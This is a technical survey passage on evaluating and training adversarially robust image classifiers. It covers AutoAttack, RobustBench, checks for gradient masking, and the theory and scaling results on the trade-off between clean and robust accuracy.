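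An explicit regulariser usually adds no random or non-differentiable parts to the network. If the network's gradients are misleading to an attacker, this arose during training. Reading the code won't reveal such gradient masking, so the evidence has to come from attacks.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings, which gives evaluators less freedom to choose a weak attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

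Two of the four use Auto-PGD, which removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. One version raises the cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, which for a correctly classified image is

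−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in order. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 this is −0.5, and it remains −0.5 if we multiply all the logits by ten, so overconfidence cannot hide the direction of attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that tries nine wrong classes in turn.

The table shows how the four attacks performed on 49 networks from published defences. The last column gives the largest gap, on any one network, between the robust accuracy under that attack and under the best attack.

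| Attack | Reason for including it | Networks with accuracy below the published figure | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy | Adapts its step size | 21 | 89 points |
| Targeted Auto-PGD on the logit ratio | Ignores the scale of the logits | 45 | Under 12 points |
| Targeted fast adaptive boundary attack | Seeks the smallest change that causes an error | 39 | 59 points |
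| Square Attack | Searches at random, without any gradient | 17 | 70 points |

Every attack except the one on the logit ratio failed badly on at least one network. Together, the attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, all but the LLR network of Qin and colleagues. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

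One of the broken defences was a CIFAR-10 network that Alvin Chan and colleagues had trained with a regularised Jacobian. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from the published 15.5% to 0.26%. Square Attack alone left it at 71.43%, so a gradient-free attack can miss a weakness that gradient attacks easily expose.

AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it RobustBench's current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because its settings are fixed and its attacks are varied. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the research, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

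### What RobustBench accepts

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It fixes ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks on the same datasets, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves, mark networks trained on additional data, and lower a network's listed robust accuracy if someone else's attack reduces it further. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network.

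The leaderboard excludes three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose input gradient is generally zero, for example because they round the input. Gradient attacks have nothing to follow, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker.
- Classifiers with random components, because their predictions vary between runs and the noise weakens standard attacks.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because backpropagating through it is very difficult or expensive.

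Such defences may still work, but no standard attack tests them reliably. A convolutional network trained with an explicit penalty normally satisfies all three rules, because the penalty is used only during training.

Satisfying the rules does not guarantee an accurate figure. Chang Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their defence, but AutoAttack found 18.50%. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The warning means that the defence should be tested with a stronger attack designed for it.

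### A testing procedure

The following checks suit a network trained with an explicit regulariser. They include all five signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues described.

1. Fix the norm and ε before training, and run the attack on an ordinary network first. At the standard ε, its accuracy should fall to about zero. If it does not, the attack is too weak or contains an error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against trusting ready-made attack code without such validation.
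2. Increase the number of steps and random starts until accuracy stops falling, and try several step sizes. A large drop after the default setting suggests masking, as with logit squeezing. So does a one-step attack that beats a many-step one.
3. Attack the difference between logits as well as the cross-entropy. A large gap between the results means that one of the losses is misleading the attack. On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy and 0.00% with the logit ratio.
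4. Add a gradient-free attack, adversarial examples from another network, and a large random sample of points within ε. If any of these finds errors that the gradient attack misses, the gradient is unreliable. The reverse result proves little. A gradient-free attack with a single start left the logit-squeezed MNIST network at 54.1%, although its accuracy under the strongest PGD attack was 5.0%.
5. Increase ε well beyond the chosen value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. An unbounded attack should reduce accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off earlier, the attack is failing.
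6. Repeat the test in a second norm. On CIFAR images, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can do everything an ℓ∞ attacker can do at 8/255. If accuracy under the ℓ2 attack is nevertheless higher, that attack has stalled. A low ℓ2 result does not indicate masking, because robustness in one norm often carries over poorly to another.
7. Design an attack for the specific penalty. If the penalty flattens the loss at clean images, start the attack away from them. If it changes the size of the logits, use a loss that ignores their scale. An extra drop of several points means that the standard attacks had overestimated the robustness.

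Passing these checks does not prove that masking is absent. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise to the network and found that the five signs miss some cases of masking. Only a valid certificate can rule out errors that no attack has found.

The checks also have to cover the exact network that someone intends to use. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) shows that some TRADES runs develop a rugged loss landscape that inflates their measured robustness. Some of these runs later recover without intervention, after a large weight update that slightly lowers clean accuracy. Choosing the best epoch by its accuracy under PGD could therefore favour one with masked gradients, so the network from the chosen epoch needs its own AutoAttack run.

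### Checking the gradient-penalty networks of 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran most of these checks on their Swin transformer, which has 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They used the standard threat model. The ordinary version of the same network had zero accuracy under the same attack. As they increased the number of PGD steps, loss and accuracy converged smoothly. Doubling the iterations of all AutoAttack's gradient attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. A larger version of AutoAttack, with additional loss functions and more than five times the computation, added 0.08 points.

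The comparisons between attacks were also consistent with a network without masking. Accuracy was 54% against 100-step PGD computed with the network's own gradient, and 63.59% when the adversarial examples came from the adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew. AutoAttack also covers the logit-difference and gradient-free attacks.

The check on the second norm was weaker. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran PGD with the ℓ2 direction of steepest ascent but kept the ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Accuracy under this attack was 65%, so it was less effective than PGD with the usual ℓ∞ direction, as expected. This result does not show how well the network would withstand an attack with an ℓ2 budget.

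They also designed no attack specifically for the gradient penalty, and instead relied on the variety within AutoAttack. Because the penalty acts only at clean images, the flat area around each image might divert some attacks. PGD from many random points near the edge of the permitted region would test this. Longer and more varied attacks found only slightly more errors, which suggests that this test would also find few.

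The evidence is thinner for convolutional networks, because the detailed checks concern the transformer and the ResNet-50s with GELU and SiLU have only AutoAttack results. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network's accuracy dropped seven points from PGD to AutoAttack, and the adversarially trained network's dropped by almost the same amount, from 48.85% to 42.05%. The penalised network's drop, which would look suspicious on its own, is therefore no sign of masking specific to the gradient penalty, but a penalised convolutional network still needs the full set of checks.

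## Measuring and limiting the loss of clean accuracy

In the ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the published adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 63.99%, which is 12.4 percentage points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. This difference is the accuracy given up for robustness, but its size depends heavily on what we compare.

### Stating the price fairly

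When the same researchers trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with their own recipe, its clean accuracy was 59.46%, a loss of almost 17 points. The architecture also matters. The table uses their figures for published networks, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Price | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
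| ResNet-50 | 76.35% | 63.99% | 12.4 points | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | 84.84% | 76.86% | 8.0 points | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 86.13% | 78.53% | 7.6 points | 59.56% |

A fair baseline for measuring the loss of clean accuracy is an ordinary network with the same architecture, training data and amount of training. This includes any additional images and epochs, since they can also help ordinary networks. Comparing different architectures can hide the loss. For example, the adversarially trained Swin-B is slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary ResNet-50.

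A single pair of accuracies also describes the method at only one setting. Training the network at several values of λ and plotting robust against clean accuracy gives a curve, and one method is clearly better than another only if its curve lies above the other's. Choosing at random between two existing networks gives a simple lower limit for such a curve. If a coin flip decides whether the ordinary or the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies each image, the expected clean accuracy is 70.2% and the expected robust accuracy is at least 17.5%. A penalised ResNet-50 with 70% clean and 15% robust accuracy would therefore be no better than the coin flip.

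The effect of the training ε on accuracy should be plotted separately. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training. Raising the training ε from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points, from 82.09% to 77.57%, and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points, from 50.72% to 50.91%.

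Some researchers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, usually their average. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Ye and colleagues list MMA with 60.60% clean and 18.40% robust accuracy, and adversarial weight perturbation with 54.10% and 25.16%. Their averages are almost equal, at 39.5 and 39.6, although the second method's robust accuracy is almost seven points higher. The undefended 18-layer network that Srinivas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 had a clean accuracy of 77.4%, so even with zero robust accuracy it would average 38.7, more than several of the defences that Wang, Ye and colleagues list. The harmonic mean, which they also report, would give such a network zero, but it still weights the two accuracies arbitrarily, so it is better to report both.

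### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no training method can produce a robust classifier without losing clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

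With η = 3/√d, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label. The average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d and a mean three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. At d = 10,000 this requires an ε of only 0.06, while the strong feature has size 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and keeps that accuracy under attack for any ε below 1.

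No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Consider inputs whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features are centred on +η. Some are clean inputs from class +1 with a misleading strong feature, which happens to 5% of that class. Others are attacked inputs from class −1 with a correct strong feature, and 95% of that class can be made to look like this. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, and whichever answer it gives is wrong for one of them. Each point of clean accuracy gained from the first group therefore loses 19 points of robust accuracy on the second. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

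δ · p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 96% limits robust accuracy to 76%, and 99% limits it to 19%.

The proof requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong (p < 1) and that an attacker can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues do not estimate p for photographs, so the theorem shows that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. More data would not help in their task, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the distribution itself.

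In their experiments on real images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, the ordinary network became more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one.

### Upper limits for any classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit that does not depend on how accurate the classifier is. They assume that a smooth generator g turns a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. If g has Lipschitz constant L and no class contains more than half the images, the share of images with a margin of at most η is at least

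1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. This is because, in a high-dimensional normal distribution, any surface that splits the probability evenly has most of the probability close to it. A flat surface through the centre has the least, and even then 95% of the vectors lie within a distance of 2 from it. The typical length of z is about √d. If the images have the same typical length and L = 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length at d = 100, but only 2% at d = 10,000. The limit is lower when there are more classes.

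The theorem would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues therefore point out that if people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with many dimensions cannot describe natural images. The smoothness assumption also fails if a gap separates the classes, because the generator would then have to jump across it between neighbouring values of z. The bound gives no information about changes smaller than that jump. Researchers can at least partly measure whether such a gap exists.

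### The law of robustness

A third argument concerns the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions too closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p).

Fitting all the examples takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd. The theorem has three assumptions:

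- The parameters have bounded size, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of the data. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.
- The labels contain noise, and the function's squared training error is below the noise level, so it has partly memorised the noise.

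The proof is mainly a counting argument. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, isoperimetry implies that the probability of fitting a random ±1 label is at most about exp(−d/L²) per example, or exp(−nd/L²) for all n examples. A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so the probability that any of them fits all n labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

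For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A 34-layer wide residual network has 46 million parameters, which gives a lower limit of √(154/46) ≈ 1.8 before constants and logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet, which they called highly speculative, was 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robustly trained network had at the time. It assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels. The usual thousand-class version has only about 1.3 million images, which lowers the estimate roughly tenfold.

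The law of robustness gives a necessary network size, but reaching that size does not guarantee robustness. The largest certified ImageNet network has two billion parameters, yet its clean accuracy is not close to that of an ordinary ResNet-50. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work in which random-features models stay non-robust at every size. The law also concerns networks that memorise noise in the training data, so it need not apply when training stops before the error falls to the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke see early stopping as a way around the law, which fits the finding by Rice and colleagues that early stopping limits robust overfitting.

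Relaxing the assumption about the inputs weakens the law considerably. Peter proved the same bound for data with heavier tails, provided that the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls like n√d/p, and for extremely large networks Peter constructed data that allow a constant this low. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for such data stops being informative at roughly 60 parameters per CIFAR-10 image instead of 3,072. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption altogether, but its bound grows only like n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and hardly restricts any network.

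None of this directly concerns accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke left the link to robust generalisation as an open problem, which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has a training error of R, and an attacker may move each input by ρ. Its worst-case training error is then at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, its error cannot fall below the noise level σ², so the gap between the two is at least

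σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. A function that fits noise therefore must have a robust generalisation gap if it is smooth enough. More and colleagues convert this into a limit on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data and recover the n^(1/d) bound, which is weak in high dimensions. For functions with small errors, they find that the limit also depends on ρ. Their analysis uses squared error and doesn't predict how much clean accuracy a robust classifier must lose.

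### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for the conflict in real datasets. If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to their midpoint, where no classifier can classify both correctly. The researchers measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

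| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε after excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. For Restricted ImageNet, this would still be true at the more usual ε of 4/255.

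They used this separation to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists. If different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can measure the distance from its input to each class and choose the closest. An unaltered image has distance 0 to its own class and at least 2r to any other. A change of size r alters each distance by at most r, so the correct class is still the closest, or at worst tied for closest. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times ε. The proof does not apply to Tsipras's task, where the weak features of the two classes overlap and there is no separation.

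This argument requires a classifier that uses every image belonging to each class, including those outside the training set. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a training photograph of a dog than to any of a cat. Separation therefore rules out one reason for the loss of clean accuracy but does not provide a way to avoid it. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training methods, which either fail to keep the network smooth around the images or generalise poorly. In their experiments, adversarial training and TRADES had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed these gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy.

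### Smaller margins where large ones do not help

If the price comes partly from the training method, better methods should lower it. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2022 that adversarial training makes some margins larger than the threat model requires, at the expense of clean accuracy. Their method, HAT, adds a term to TRADES that restrains these excess margins, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes. It works as follows:

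1. Find an adversarial change δ for the image x.
2. Go twice as far, to the helper example x + 2δ.
3. Label the helper example with the class that an ordinary network predicts for x + δ.
4. Train on this example along with the usual TRADES loss.

If δ fools the ordinary network, the helper example x + 2δ is labelled with the wrong class. TRADES still pushes the decision boundary beyond x + δ, while the new term pulls it back to before x + 2δ. The new term is unusual among explicit regularisers in this field because it makes margins smaller.

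*HALO* (2025) describes HAT as a better compromise than TRADES at similar robustness. On CIFAR-10, *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists an 18-layer HAT network with 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack. This is about two points better on both measures than the plain adversarial training baseline of Wang, Ye and colleagues. On a 34-layer wide network, HAT reached 86.12% and 51.75%. The plain adversarially trained baseline in the weight-perturbation experiments had 86.07% and 52.60%, so HAT's advantage disappears against a well-tuned baseline. These figures come from separate experiments, and a comparison using the same training recipe could give different results.

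Researchers disagree about how to train on images close to the decision boundary. Some methods give them more weight because they are the most vulnerable, and others attack them less. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the attack on different images with their Robust Alignment method. They defined boundary images as those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with ε = 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the attack on these images during training hardly changed robustness, whereas weakening it on all the other images lowered robustness considerably.

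When Wang, Ye and colleagues added their full method, with the blended consistency term, to ReBAT, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 0.8 and 0.5 points. On TinyImageNet, a wide network gained 1.5 and 1.3 points over plain adversarial training. The improvement in both measures is evidence that part of the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. But an ordinary network has a clean accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10, so a gain of 0.7 points leaves most of the loss in place. The researchers attribute the loss to a mismatch between distances in pixel space and distances in the network's hidden layers, but these accuracy figures cannot confirm that explanation.

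### Larger networks and more data

Data and compute have had a much larger effect. A million generated images raised the clean accuracy of a wide TRADES network by more than six points while also raising its robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far this can go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using TRADES and the smooth activation SiLU. To the resulting losses they fitted the formula

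loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

When the training images are realistic, the most efficient plan is to increase model size (N) and dataset size (D) at about the same rate. The previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same training compute. The largest run used 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. A fair measure of how much clean accuracy it lost would require an ordinary network trained on the same 500 million images.

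Even with unlimited data and compute, the formula predicts a plateau near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. To see why a limit might exist, three members of the team classified the 2,629 adversarial images that fooled their best network, and got about 64% right. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

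The match between the two figures of 90% suggests a limit but does not prove one. The prediction extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude of compute and assumes the same kind of network and training. The human figure comes from three people and from attacks on one network, and attacks designed to fool people might lower it. Still, the invalid images reveal a gap in the argument from class separation. No two CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, yet a change of 8/255 can apparently alter some images enough that a person would label them differently. A network with perfect robust accuracy would therefore disagree with people on those images.

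Data may matter even more for certified robustness. Prach and Lampert (2024) found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that doubling the training data adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy. They conclude, like Yang and colleagues, that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise. If each doubling adds five points, a gain of 20 points needs 16 times as many images. For uncertified networks, adding generated images brings much smaller gains once there are many of them. In the TRADES experiments with a fixed training time, going from one million to 50 million added only 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

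Abundant data also changes how clean and robust accuracy vary with λ. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. Raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. Without generated images, a larger β had improved robustness while reducing clean accuracy, but here it lowered both. A value of β copied from an experiment on a small dataset can therefore reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness.

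### The leading results and the part regularisers play in them

The table lists leading results under AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network, 94 layers | TRADES, generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network, 82 layers, with noise and filters | TRADES, generated images | 90.12% | 74.32% |
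| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | TRADES, generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer, ViT-L/2 | TRADES, generated images | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | Adversarial training | 78.53% | 59.56% |

The second row comes from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters…* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), which adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter, both in training and in use. The same architecture without these steps had 93.04% clean and 71.41% robust accuracy, so part of the gain in robustness came from giving up clean accuracy, although the version with these steps also trained on fewer generated images. RobustBench excludes classifiers with random components. Robust accuracy was 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking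 contributes to the network's advantage against larger attacks.

Much of the ViT-L/2 network's lead comes from long training. Training for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97% and its clean accuracy by one point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues listed the Swin-L network as the state of the art for ImageNet in 2024. On the smaller Swin-B, their gradient penalty matched adversarial training in clean accuracy but not in robustness.

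All the CIFAR networks in the table use the TRADES divergence between the predictions for clean and adversarial images as their only explicit regulariser for robustness. None explicitly penalises the input gradient, margin, curvature or Lipschitz constant. The 94-layer network and the transformers also use label smoothing, which acts as a penalty on the logit margin. In the transformer experiments, label smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point, while training on a mixture with 90% generated images instead of real images alone raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD by 17 points.
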